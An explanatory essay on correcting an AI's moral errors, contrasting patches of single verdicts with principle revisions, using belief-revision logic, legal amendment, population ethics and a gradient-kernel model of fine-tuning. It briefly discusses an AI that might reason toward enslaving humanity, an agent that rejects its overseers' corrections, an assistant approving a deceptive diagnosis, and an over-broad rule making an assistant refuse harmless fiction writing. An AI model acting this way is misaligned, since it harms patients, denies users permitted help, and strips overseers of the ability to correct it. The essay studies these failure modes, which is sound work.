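# Correcting an AI's moral mistakes: fixing single verdicts or revising principles

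## Two ways to correct a moral mistake

Machine ethics is the study, in philosophy and computer science, of how to make artificial systems judge and act rightly, which includes how to correct their moral mistakes. An AI system that gives advice or acts on people's behalf will sometimes get a moral question wrong. Its overseers can then correct that one judgment or change the general principle behind it. Correcting only the judgment may leave related mistakes in place, but changing the principle may alter many judgments, including some that were right.

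### A lie about a diagnosis

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to advise its doctors. A biopsy shows that a patient has pancreatic cancer. Her son begs the doctor to tell her it is only inflammation, because the truth would terrify her. The doctor asks the assistant whether that would be right, and the assistant approves because the lie would spare her distress.

Doctors do get such requests. In *Delivering serious news in palliative care and its relationship with moral distress*, physicians reported withholding information at the family's request more often than any other source of moral conflict. *Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma*, an article on talking to patients with an aggressive brain cancer, advises doctors to show respect for the family's values but explain that the medical team will not lie to patients. By that standard, the assistant has made a mistake. But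 some patients and doctors interviewed for *Disclosure of true medical information*, a study in Bangladesh, thought deception acceptable when it prevents anxiety. The example assumes the stricter view is right, because correcting a judgment requires first deciding what the correct judgment is.

A verdict is an agent's judgment or choice about what is right in one case. A principle is a general moral claim from which verdicts on many cases should follow. The overseers of the hospital's assistant can try to correct either. A patch targets one verdict or a small set of similar ones. Here it would be "this lie is wrong". A principle revision changes a general premise and lets the verdicts follow. Here it might be "never state a falsehood".

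The patch covers a patient with cancer and a false report of inflammation. It doesn't settle what the assistant should advise if the patient's husband, whom she has asked the doctor to keep informed, asks the same question and the son wants him deceived too. It also doesn't cover a doctor who admits the cancer and then promises a cure that no surgeon could deliver. If the assistant approved of the first lie because such lies spare distress, it will probably approve of these too.

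A patch can also turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in which the AI company Anthropic describes how its model Claude should behave, mentions a person with a difficult diagnosis who may want to talk it through without hearing how likely a treatment is to work. An assistant that wrongly learned from the patch that bad news must always be shared would start advising doctors to tell such patients the odds of success even when they don't want to hear them.

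The rule "never state a falsehood" deals with the husband and the promised cure, but it also applies when a would-be murderer asks where his victim is hiding. Before the revision, the assistant would have advised sending him to the wrong address, which nearly everyone thinks is right (Immanuel Kant is the famous exception). The new rule prevents the assistant from giving that advice. Read literally, it also forbids an actor's lines and a persuasive essay written on request. Askell and colleagues avoid this last problem by limiting Claude's honesty norms to sincere assertions, which are first-person claims that something is true. The norms don't cover performative assertions, which both sides know are not direct expressions of the speaker's own views.

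The rule is too narrow as well as too broad. The doctor could truthfully say that the biopsy found inflamed tissue and leave out the cancer. *Avoiding Deception and Nondisclosure in Clinical Practice* counts selectively omitting critical facts as deception, along with deliberate falsehood, and a patient who wrongly believes she has no cancer has lost much the same thing in either case. So a revised principle can miss some of the errors that prompted the revision.

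### Agents that learn from cases and agents that reason from premises

How a correction spreads depends partly on where the assistant's verdicts come from. An intuition-trained agent learned its moral judgments from many labelled or demonstrated cases, with no stated theory. A theory-driven agent derives its verdicts from explicit moral premises and facts. The literature usually calls these approaches bottom-up and top-down, and *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) traces machine ethics back to both. Critics of the bottom-up approach complain that it offers no transparent justification for its answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) says that the explicit rules of the top-down approach often work poorly in complex situations where much depends on context. It also cites Delphi, a model that learned from 1.7 million human annotations, as an example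 of bottom-up training, and describes hybrid methods that seek a "reflective equilibrium", a balance between learned norms and guiding principles.

If the hospital's assistant is theory-driven, its approval of the lie follows from a principle, something like "do whatever causes the least distress", and the fact that the truth would distress the patient. An overseer can find and read that principle. If the assistant is intuition-trained, it approves because the case resembles others from its training, perhaps from clinics where doctors habitually soften a diagnosis, and the overseer has no principle to look up.

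Today's large language models fit neither description neatly. Developers first train such a model to predict text, using an enormous body of writing. This training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. A developer may supply conversations that contain the answers it wants, or several answers to one question ranked from best to worst, and the training adjusts the weights to make the preferred answers more probable. Because the same weights produce the model's answers on every subject, adjusting them to change one answer can also change others.

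Developers also write principles down in a constitution, which OpenAI calls a model spec, describing how their model should think and behave. They can have the model consult this document before each answer, but in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026), who helped write Claude's constitution, thinks its more important use is in creating and grading training data. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, Claude uses the document to write conversations where the constitution might be relevant, responses that follow it, and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic can then train future versions of Claude on this data. The model therefore learns much of what it knows about a written principle from cases.

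The documents also contain cases. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a text that combines firm rules, defaults that users can override, and short worked examples, which usually pair a good answer to a hard request with a bad one. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The good answer provides the plan, while the bad one demands an ethical justification first. OpenAI includes such examples because a value like "be honest" is not a complete decision procedure. It doesn't settle what the model should do when honesty and warmth conflict. OpenAI decided that the model should be polite but not tell white lies that amount to flattery and work against the user's interest. The company compares this combination of rules and examples to a written constitution with case law around it.

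In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and minimising harm. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the aim was for models to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) still reads the result as a set of rules of action, and contrasts it with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's document. However, both companies train their models on a mixture of cases and written principles.

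Rewriting the document therefore does not by itself change the model. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI conceded its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. In March, OpenAI had already given some reasons for the gap. Training may lag behind the text. A model can also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave in unintended ways in a situation unlike those it trained on. An overseer who revises a principle in a constitution still has to find out how training on the new text changed the model.

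### Four combinations

Overseers can use patches and principle revisions on both intuition-trained and theory-driven agents. They can patch a theory by writing exceptions into it, and they can teach a principle to a model trained on intuitions.

Arvan (2022), in *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, discusses a case in which overseers revise a theory-driven agent's principle. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had proposed an AI whose sole objective is to satisfy human preferences, which it would infer from human behaviour. Some people prefer that others suffer, so Russell amended the proposal to have the AI ignore such preferences. Arvan imagines developers who code this amendment strictly, and identify the forbidden preferences by behaviour that makes other people show signs of severe distress, such as screaming or weeping. The resulting AI would plausibly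 try to free all imprisoned criminals, keep the Allies from fighting the Nazis, and stop parents from sending a misbehaving child to its room. Revising the principle again, to minimise total suffering, might correct those verdicts, but Arvan argues that an AI with that aim could reason that enslaving humanity would cause less suffering on balance.

This is a thought experiment, and one might object that no competent developer would code so crude a definition. Arvan replies that a more flexible reading does not look reliable either, whether the developers set the amount of flexibility or the machine learns it. That claim is harder to establish by reasoning alone. The point about strict premises does not depend on it, because a theory-driven agent applies a premise wherever its terms apply, including to cases its drafters never considered.

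The overseers could instead patch the same assistant by keeping the old premise and adding an exception. It would do whatever causes the least distress, but never advise telling a patient that a malignant tumour is harmless. Every other verdict would come from the distress premise, so the assistant would still recommend that the doctor lie to the husband.

With an intuition-trained assistant, a patch would probably mean fine-tuning on the corrected case and perhaps a few dozen variants of it. An alternative is model editing, which changes a model's weights or context and is meant to give a new answer to a chosen input while leaving other answers the same. Askell and colleagues suspect that training in even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects. For example, they fear that a model trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even in the unusual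 case where this does the person no good, may learn a general trait of covering itself before meeting people's needs. Overseers therefore cannot be sure that a patch will affect only the cases they meant to correct.

Finally, overseers can try to teach an intuition-trained assistant a principle. They might write out what honesty requires of a doctor and why, generate conversations from that text in hospitals, shops and classrooms, and train the assistant on all of it. Anthropic favours something close to this for Claude. Askell and colleagues think that good judgment combined with a minimal set of well-understood rules tends to generalize better than rules imposed without explanation, though they present this as their current understanding, not a measured result. They also grant that clear rules have advantages, above all predictability, and prefer them where errors would be very serious.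 Instead of a premise it reasons from, the assistant may learn a habit that matches the principle in all the training cases but departs from it in some others.

### Counting errors and weighing them

In all four combinations, a correction can fail in two ways. It can leave missed errors, which are wrong verdicts of the kind it was meant to fix that stay wrong, and it can cause side effects, which are right verdicts that become wrong. Suppose an agent starts with *E* wrong verdicts, all of the kind in question. If a correction fixes *F* of them and makes *S* right verdicts wrong, then *E* − *F* missed errors remain, and the total number of errors is *E* − *F* + *S*.

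This example uses invented numbers to show how the two interact. Suppose the hospital's assistant gives verdicts on 1,000 cases and gets 60 wrong, each time by approving a lie to spare somebody distress. The patch fixes 10 of these errors but makes 2 correct verdicts wrong. The principle revision fixes 55 but makes 95 correct verdicts wrong. The last column of the table assumes that an original error does ten times as much harm as a new one.

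| Correction | Fixed | Missed errors | Side effects | Errors afterwards | Harm at ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 600 |
| Patch | 10 | 50 | 2 | 52 | 502 |
| Principle revision | 55 | 5 | 95 | 100 | 145 |

The patch leaves fewer errors than the revision, which leaves the assistant with more than it had at the start. But if an old error does 10 units of harm and a new one does 1, the patch leaves 50 × 10 + 2 = 502 units of harm and the revision leaves 5 × 10 + 95 = 145. If an old error is *w* times as bad as a new one, the two corrections do equal harm when 50*w* + 2 = 5*w* + 95, which puts *w* at about 2.07. The revision does less harm at any ratio above that.

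Whether ten to one is a reasonable weight depends on how severe the errors are. Askell and colleagues list the severity of a harm, including whether it is reversible, separately from its breadth, or how many people it affects. A patient who declines treatment because she believes she has an inflammation may lose months of life. If a typical side effect of the new rule is that the assistant refuses to help a nurse write a villain's dialogue, ten to one is far too low. But some side effects may be more serious, and a single weight for the whole group hides the difference. Suppose that one of the 95 is the case of the murderer at the door, and that sending him to the right address counts for 500 units of harm while the other 94 count for one each. The revision now leaves 50 + 94 + 500 = 644 units, more than the patch and more than no correction. To compare two corrections, overseers need to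 know both how many verdicts each one changes and how bad each remaining error is.

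## How a revised principle changes other verdicts

Suppose that the hospital's assistant is theory-driven, and that it derives its approval of the lie about the pancreatic cancer from three premises:

1. Aim: the right act is the one that maximizes expected welfare.
2. Welfare: a person's welfare is the pleasure she feels minus the distress she feels.
3. Fact: the truth would distress the patient, and the lie would spare her this without costing anyone as much.

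It follows that the doctor should tell the lie. The argument is valid, so an overseer who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one premise, but logic alone does not determine which one.

Fact may be wrong, since patients may usually find out, from the treatment or from their own decline, and then suffer more than if they had been told the truth. In that case the assistant's mistake was about psychology rather than ethics. Welfare may be wrong instead, if a woman who is mistaken about something as important as her own cancer is badly off however calm she feels. An overseer could also reject Aim and hold that the doctor should maximize expected welfare only by means that deceive nobody.

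Each of these repairs makes the assistant advise against the lie, but three more cases show how they differ. A woman hurt in a car crash has an hour to live and asks whether her son is safe, when he died beside her. A widower does not know that his late wife had an affair, and he has not asked. A murderer comes to the door and asks where his intended victim is hiding.

| Case | Original premises | Fact repaired | Welfare repaired | Aim repaired |
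|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with cancer | Lie | Tell the truth | Tell the truth | Tell the truth |
| Dying woman asks about her son | Lie | Lie | Tell the truth | Do not lie |
| Widower who has not asked | Say nothing | Say nothing | Tell him | Say nothing |
| Murderer at the door | Lie | Lie | Lie | Do not lie |

The assistant still approves of lying to the dying woman after Fact is repaired, because she will not live to discover the lie. She should hear the truth if Welfare is repaired and gives enough weight to understanding one's own life. So should the widower, who on this view has been badly off for years without feeling it. The verdict on lying to the murderer stays the same after a change to Welfare, because the victim's life easily outweighs the murderer's interest in an accurate belief, but it changes if Aim is revised.

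All three repairs also protect the patient's husband, who would soon find out about a lie. But the patient's case gives overseers no reason to prefer one repair to another. To choose, they have to look at verdicts on less similar cases, or at evidence that bears directly on a premise. Only Fact can be tested with ordinary evidence, since a hospital can study how deceived patients fare.

### What the theory of belief revision leaves open

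Philosophers and computer scientists have a general theory of such choices. *On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) describes how a rational agent should give up a belief or take in a new one. The theory, known as AGM, represents beliefs as sentences. Its standard form assumes that the agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. No real agent does, but the assumption keeps the logic simple.

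AGM has three operations on a set of beliefs *K*. Expansion, *K* + *p*, adds the sentence *p* and whatever then follows. Contraction, *K* ÷ *p*, takes *p* out, along with enough other beliefs that *p* no longer follows from the rest. Revision, *K* \* *p*, puts *p* in and keeps the whole consistent. The Levi identity, which owes its name to the philosopher Isaac Levi, builds revision out of the other two:

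*K* \* *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*

Before the assistant can accept a claim, it must give up the belief that the claim is false. In the hospital case, it must stop believing that the lie to the patient is right before it can add the belief that the lie is wrong.

The difficult step is the contraction. Suppose the three premises are the only beliefs the assistant holds in their own right, and it derives everything else from them. The largest sets of premises that don't imply that the lie is right are Aim with Welfare, Aim with Fact, and Welfare with Fact. In AGM, a "selection function" picks the best of these sets, including any ties, and the agent keeps whatever the picked sets have in common. If the function picks one set, the assistant loses one premise. If it picks both Aim with Welfare and Aim with Fact, the assistant keeps only Aim. If it picks all three sets, they have no premise in common,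 so the assistant loses its entire theory by retracting one verdict.

The guiding idea of AGM is minimal change, which means giving up beliefs only when forced to, and then as few as possible. This is a reason not to throw out the entire theory, but it does not help in choosing which premise to drop, because dropping any one of them blocks the conclusion. A minimal change to the theory also does not necessarily minimize harm, since dropping a single premise may reverse thousands of verdicts.

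Gärdenfors proposed that an agent should give up its least entrenched beliefs first, meaning those least useful in inquiry and deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives the example of natural laws, which should generally be kept over single factual statements because laws explain more.

This advice fails badly in the hospital case. Aim and Welfare are the assistant's general laws and Fact is a single statement about one woman, so the assistant gives up Fact. But Aim and Welfare, together with the new belief that the lie is wrong, imply that Fact is false. The assistant would therefore conclude from an instruction about honesty that the truth will not cause this patient more distress than the lie would prevent, whatever her son and her nurses report. It might then advise the doctor to break the news with no preparation and nobody at the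 patient's side. Overseers would do better to entrench well-supported facts above contested ethical claims. AGM permits that ranking and many others. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) apply these questions to language models in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, and they note that philosophers have not agreed on a single theory of which beliefs to give up.

AGM also doesn't supply the new premise. If the assistant gives up Welfare and accepts that the lie is wrong, it can infer that welfare is something other than pleasure minus distress, but not what welfare is. Somebody has to decide that, and the verdict on the widower depends on the decision.

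Finally, two agents can agree on everything and still respond differently to the same correction. The Encyclopedia gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob holds the second because he believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. An overseer who had only asked for their opinions beforehand could not have predicted this difference. Two assistants that give identical verdicts can likewise respond differently to a correction if one derives its verdict on the husband from Welfare and the other holds it as a separate rule.

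### Amending a body of rules

AGM grew partly out of law, where repealing one rule can affect others. *Normative Change* (Maranhão, Casini and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a code with two rules: Brasilia is the capital of Brazil, and the federal administration must be in the capital. Legislators then enact a rule that the administration must be in Rio de Janeiro. The new rule is consistent with either old rule alone but not with both together, so keeping it means dropping at least one of them.

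If the legislators keep only the rule that Brasilia is the capital, the city may keep a budget for housing an administration that has left. If they keep only the rule that the administration must be in the capital, no rule names the capital, and naming any city but Rio would bring the contradiction back. If they drop both rules, courts will not know how to apply any other rule that mentions the capital. Saying where they want the administration therefore does not determine what the law is.

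Alchourrón and Makinson (1981), in *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic*, showed that ranking the rules of a code can turn an indefinite repeal into a definite one. Lawyers already use such rankings, preferring rules from higher authorities to those from lower ones, later rules to earlier ones, and specific rules to general ones. But the preference for later rules can clash with the preference for specific ones, and a ranking settles such clashes only as far as its drafters foresaw them. Maranhão and colleagues imagine a new statute that lets companies running federal roads exploit the roadside commercially, and an older one that lets electricity companies use the same land for their lines. The road companies have the later rule, but both sides can argue that their own rule is more specific.

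Revising a definition causes a different problem, because it changes every rule that uses the defined term. An international treaty classed software as literary work, which gave programmers copyright in their code but also an author's right to withdraw a work from distribution after coming to regret it. Several countries then had to remove that right for software. The assistant's Welfare premise is also a definition, so an overseer who rewrites it with cancer patients in mind also changes every rule about sedation, restraint or resuscitation that mentions welfare.

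Maranhão and colleagues also give a legal counterpart to Abe and Bob. One criminal code protects people too young to consent, and a general rule about legal competence sets that age at under 14. Another code has the same rules but also states the limit of 14 separately in its criminal section. The two codes impose the same obligations. If legislators raise the age of competence to 16, the first code immediately protects 15-year-olds, but courts applying the second must decide whether the old limit still stands.

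### From total welfare to average welfare

The Aim premise is incomplete. When a choice affects how many people will ever live, "maximize welfare" could mean maximizing the total or the average. Population ethics, the branch of philosophy that deals with such choices, offers the clearest examples of how revising a principle changes verdicts, because the verdicts can be worked out by arithmetic.

Total utilitarianism ranks populations by the sum of their members' welfare. Sakamoto (2025), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, compares 10 people with decent lives, each at a welfare level of 10, with 101 people who barely survive in poverty, each at a level of 1. The totals are 100 and 101, so total utilitarianism ranks the poor population higher. The philosopher Derek Parfit used the name "repugnant conclusion" for the general result that, for any population with very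 high welfare, some larger population whose members have lives barely worth living is better.

The obvious revision is to rank populations by average welfare. The averages in Sakamoto's example are 10 and 1, so the population with decent lives ranks higher, however many poor lives are added to the other.

Suppose a population of 10 people at 100 could grow in one of two ways. The first adds one person at −50, whose life is so full of torment that it is worse than no life at all. The second adds 100 people at +50, whose lives are well worth living. Adding the tormented person brings the average to (1,000 − 50) / 11, or about 86.4, while adding the hundred good lives brings it to (1,000 + 5,000) / 110, or about 54.5. The average view therefore favors adding the tormented person, and would do so until that life fell to −400, where the two averages are equal. Total utilitarianism gives the right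 verdict here, 6,000 to 950, so the average view's wrong verdict is a side effect of the revision.

Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, named this the sadistic conclusion, meaning that it can be better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare. Parfit pointed out another defect in the average view. If everyone is in hell, the view implies that people should have children who will suffer slightly less than their parents. For example, if ten people are at −100, adding ten more at −90 would raise the average to −95.

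Philosophers and economists have tried revising the principle again. Yew-Kwang Ng multiplied average welfare by a number that grows with the population but levels off, so that his theory resembles the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones. Arrhenius tests one version on a population of one person with welfare 100. Adding two people at +1 gives a value of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94. The sadistic conclusion therefore returns, because adding a person with negative welfare ranks above adding two people with positive welfare.

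Theodore Sider formulated a principle that counts the best-off person's welfare in full and discounts the welfare of each happy person below them more heavily. This avoids the repugnant conclusion but favours inequality. If each step down multiplies welfare by 0.9, two people at 50 count as 50 + 45 = 95, while one at 60 and one at 39 count as 60 + 35.1 = 95.1. The principle ranks the unequal pair higher even though their total welfare is lower. Sider declined to endorse it for this reason.

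Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson instead subtracted a fixed "critical level" from each person's welfare before adding up. With a critical level of 10, a hundred people at +5 contribute −500 and one person at −50 contributes −60, so the principle again implies that it is better to add the one person in torment.

### Arrhenius's impossibility theorems

One might hope that a cleverer formula would avoid all of these verdicts. Arrhenius proved that none can, if it ranks every possible population by welfare alone and meets three modest conditions:

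- Dominance: if two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, the first is better.
- Addition: if it is bad to add some people who are worse off than the existing ones, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are worse off still.
- Minimal non-extreme priority: for some number *n*, adding *n* people with very high welfare and one with slightly negative welfare is at least as good as adding *n* + 1 people with very low positive welfare.

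Any such ranking implies the repugnant conclusion, the sadistic conclusion or the anti-egalitarian conclusion. The anti-egalitarian conclusion is that a perfectly equal population can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare.

The proof assumes that a ranking avoids all three conclusions, and then leads round in a circle through five populations:

1. A group of excellent lives, some further excellent lives, and one slightly bad life.
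2. The original excellent group and some lives barely worth living.
3. The original excellent group and a larger number of slightly poorer lives.
4. As many people as in population 3, all equal, and all a little worse off than anyone there.
5. As many people again, made up of all the excellent lives from population 1 and a crowd so large and so poor that the average is lower than in population 4.

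Population 1 is at least as good as 2, by minimal non-extreme priority. Population 3 is better than 4, by Dominance. Population 4 is at least as good as 5, because otherwise an unequal population with a lower average would be better than an equal one. Population 5 is at least as good as 1, because otherwise adding one bad life would be better than adding many lives worth living.

The remaining step, from population 2 to 3, takes more work. Avoiding the repugnant conclusion requires some excellent group to be at least as good as any number of poor lives, and the proof starts from such a group. An equal population of poor lives can be at least as good as the mixture in population 3, so the excellent group alone is at least as good as population 3. If population 2 were worse than 3, adding population 2's poor lives to the excellent group would be bad. But then, by Addition, adding the larger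 and poorer crowd would be at least as bad, so population 2 would not be worse than 3 after all. Population 2 is therefore at least as good as 3, which completes the cycle and makes population 1 better than itself.

Anyone who revises such a theory must therefore choose which unwelcome verdict to accept or which condition to violate. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), Arrhenius reached a similar result from logically weaker conditions. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) applies his work to AI systems' objectives, as part of an argument against giving a highly general AI a utility function.

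The theorem applies to verdicts wherever they come from, so it is not an argument for patches. An agent trained on intuitions that matched every one of these intuitions would also judge population 1 better than itself, through a chain of comparisons with the other four. The theorem also does not show that every moral principle faces the same problem. Nobody has proved, for example, that all possible rules about lying to patients have unacceptable implications.

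We might also avoid the proof's conclusion by denying its assumption that every pair of populations can be compared. Arrhenius concedes that this is logically possible but doubts that it helps. If only welfare counts, and we can compare one person's welfare with another's, it is hard to see why we could not compare a population of excellent lives with one of barely tolerable lives. His reply is weaker against someone who thinks that liberty counts as well as welfare, and that no common scale measures both.

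Sakamoto shows that the impossibility depends on the exact conditions. His formula avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusion while treating everyone impartially. It never counts a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one as a loss, provided it does not reverse their positions, and it always counts a gain to one person that harms no one else as an improvement. The formula adds a function of total welfare that cannot exceed some ceiling to the geometric mean of everyone's welfare, which drops to zero if anyone is at zero or below. Ten people at 100 have a geometric mean of 100. Adding one person at exactly zero, whose life is neither good nor bad, lowers it to 0, and adding a million more such people changes nothing further. Sakamoto proves that the impossibility returns if one also requires that large enough gains to the original people can make up for adding one person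 at zero.

### When an unwelcome verdict is a discovery

All of this counts against revising principles only if the unwelcome verdicts are wrong. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, considered a case much like the repugnant conclusion and did not see it as a problem for utilitarianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* quotes his remark that, on utilitarian principles, the best population size is not the one with the highest average happiness, though economists of Malthus's school often assumed it was. When the principle conflicted with common opinion, he concluded that common opinion was mistaken about what the principle required.

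There are good reasons for his attitude. If every surprising verdict refuted the theory behind it, nobody could learn anything from a theory. Intuitions about huge populations are also poor evidence, since nobody can imagine ten billion lives or feel the difference between ten billion and ten trillion. *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary* reports a joint statement in the journal *Utilitas* by 29 philosophers and economists, who hold that a theory of population ethics can be minimally adequate without avoiding the repugnant conclusion. In *Repugnant conclusions*, Spears and Budolfson go further and argue that every candidate ranking in population economics implies some version of the conclusion. They define it more broadly than usual, but if they are right, the repugnant conclusion gives no reason to prefer one ranking to another.

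The sadistic conclusion also has defenders. *Embracing the “sadistic” conclusion* calls it practically void of content and trivial to accept. This view has some merit, because anyone who already thinks that adding mediocre lives can make a population worse should expect that adding enough of them will sometimes be worse than adding one bad life. That argument is much harder to apply to the hundred people at +50, whose lives are good by any ordinary standard.

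The best argument for revising principles is that a single principle can correct many prejudiced verdicts at once. Sakamoto's requirement of impartiality, which economists call anonymity, states that a population is equally good whichever of its members has which level of welfare. Ten different levels of welfare can be distributed among ten people in 3,628,800 ways, all equally good under this premise. It rules out favouring men, the rich, or any other group, including those its drafters never thought to list. A hospital that found its assistant recommending less pain relief for prisoners could correct that verdict alone, but it would then have to notice separately that the assistant did the same to patients with a strong accent. The premise that equal pain deserves equal relief corrects both verdicts, along with others that nobody at the hospital has yet recognized as prejudiced. Peter Singer's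 case for animals extends the same premise to other species, reaching a verdict that most people did not expect and many have since come to accept.

However, the assistant that approved of the lie could use the same defence. Its verdict was also unexpected, and it also followed from premises that many people find attractive. The verdict of Arvan's imagined AI, that enslaving humanity would reduce suffering, followed from such premises too. Standard AGM avoids this standoff by always accepting the new sentence. In a variant called semi-revision, the agent accepts a sentence that contradicts its beliefs only if the sentence has more epistemic value than they do. Such an agent could reject a correction because of the premises its overseers meant to correct.

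So the overseers need a way to tell a discovery from a mistake. One test is whether the intuition has an origin that discredits it. Intuitions that favour one's own group are suspect because people gain from them, and intuitions about billions of lives are suspect because people can't picture that many. Nothing similar discredits the judgment that the doctor should tell the patient the truth, since it involves only one woman and telling her the truth is harder for the doctor. Another test is whether the premise has support apart from the disputed verdict. Checking this usually means going back and forth between principles and cases.

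### Adding exceptions

Overseers who trust both a principle and a verdict that contradicts it may want to keep the principle and add an exception. Maranhão and colleagues call this refinement and describe a legal dispute in which it worked well. Police need one kind of court order to search a person's property and another to intercept communications, and courts have disagreed about which one they need to read messages stored on a phone. Germany's Constitutional Court treated the messages as stored data, which counts as property, while a Brazilian court in 2014 treated them as communication. Either classification affects every other rule about data or correspondence. In a similar case about searches during an arrest, the United States Supreme Court kept the general power to search property but made an exception for the digital contents of phones. This exception changed less of the surrounding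 law than a new definition would have.

Exceptions work less well in a theory that has to rank outcomes. Suppose that overseers keep total utilitarianism but add that a population in which everyone's welfare is below 10 is never better than one in which everyone's is above 50. Take 10 people at 60, 100 people at 20, and 1,000 people at 9. The totals are 600, 2,000 and 9,000. The exception stops the assistant from preferring the thousand to the ten, but it does not apply to the hundred, so the assistant still prefers the hundred to the ten and the thousand to the hundred. It would therefore move from ten excellent lives to a thousand poor ones in two steps, even though it refuses to do so in one. Blocking one of those steps would take a second exception, and somebody could then find a series of steps that avoids that exception too.

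With enough exceptions, a theory turns into a list of cases. Whether this has happened depends on whether the exceptions settle cases their drafters did not consider, not just on how many there are, since a long statute can still express a few ideas. For example, "Never deceive people about a decision that is theirs to make" is an exception to the Aim premise that gives a reason and covers both the patient with cancer and the patient whose doctor promises an impossible cure, while "Never tell a patient that a malignant tumour is harmless" covers only the patient with cancer.

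If three of the broader exceptions correct 55 of the assistant's 60 errors, and also correct similar errors that nobody had found when the overseers wrote the exceptions, the assistant still has a theory, and arguably a better one. If correcting those 55 errors takes 55 exceptions, the overseers have only added a list of answers to the old principle, and the assistant would still apply that principle to any case not on the list. Alchourrón had a related complaint that logics which leave a rule standing and block its effects obscure the fact that somebody has revised the premises.

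## Why fixing one verdict can leave related errors in place

When overseers write an exception into a theory, anyone can read which cases it covers. An intuition-trained assistant has no written theory to read. If the overseers fine-tune it on the case of the patient with pancreatic cancer and the answer "do not tell her this lie", the example doesn't specify which other lies the correction should cover. Which ones it does cover depends on which cases the model already treats as alike.

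### What one training step does to other cases

Suppose the assistant gives each case *x* a score *f*(*x*), which is positive if it approves and negative if it disapproves. The score depends on the model's weights, and the gradient, ∇*f*(*x*), lists how fast the score would change if each weight rose slightly on its own.

A training step on the cancer case then has three parts:

1. The model produces its score, and a loss function measures how far this is from the answer the overseers want. Let *g* be the rate at which the loss rises with the score. It is positive here, because approval is the mistake.
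2. The training algorithm changes every weight in proportion to its sensitivity on the cancer case, in the direction that lowers the loss. The change in the weights is −η*g*∇*f*(*x*), where η is a small number that sets the size of the step.
3. The new weights also produce the score for every other case *x*′. To a first approximation, that score changes as follows:

Δ*f*(*x*′) ≈ −η*g* *K*(*x*′, *x*), where *K*(*x*′, *x*) = ∇*f*(*x*′) · ∇*f*(*x*)

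*K*, called the neural tangent kernel, is the sum over all weights of the product of the two cases' sensitivities to each weight. It is large if the same weights push both scores the same way, and near zero if the two cases depend on different weights. In effect, it measures how similar two cases are within the model, and that similarity comes from everything the model has trained on.

The formula implies that a patch changes the score on *x*′ by *K*(*x*′, *x*) / *K*(*x*, *x*) times as much as it changes the score on *x*. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the patch lowers the score for the cancer lie by 4 points.

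| Case | Similarity ratio | Score before | Score after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lie about the cancer | 1 | +2.0 | −2.0 | Corrected |
| The same lie in other words | 0.9 | +2.0 | −1.6 | Corrected |
| A mechanic tells an anxious driver that his worn brakes are sound | 0.15 | +1.8 | +1.2 | Missed error |
| A doctor tells a patient that she has an inflammation, which is what the biopsy found | 0.8 | +2.5 | −0.7 | Side effect |

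The mechanic's lie is wrong for much the same reason as the doctor's, but the two cases share almost no vocabulary, and in this example the model handles them with mostly different weights. The honest doctor's case, however, has the same biopsy, the same frightened patient and the same word "inflammation" as the lying doctor's. After the verdict on the doctor's lie is corrected, the assistant therefore still approves of the mechanic's lie and now objects to a true diagnosis.

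Training harder on the same case would not help. To bring the mechanic's score down to zero, the patch would have to lower the score on the cancer lie by 12 points instead of 4, which would also lower the honest doctor's score by 9.6 points. With the usual loss functions, training would nearly stop before then, because *g* shrinks towards zero once the model confidently gives the desired answer. Overseers would do better to add the honest doctor to the training set, labelled "approve", and the mechanic, labelled "disapprove", but they can only do this for cases they have thought of.

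The formula holds exactly only for very small steps. A real patch takes many, and *K* drifts as the weights change.

### Which cases a model treats as alike

Most of the measurements concern facts, because it is easier to check a model's answer about the capital of France than its judgment about lying. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, edited facts in two language models and compared the gradients of each edited fact with those of related facts that should have changed too. They measured similarity as *K* divided by the product of the two gradients' lengths. Edits carried over better to related facts when the gradients were more similar, with a correlation as high as 0.85, though they note that this does not show that the similarity causes the effect.

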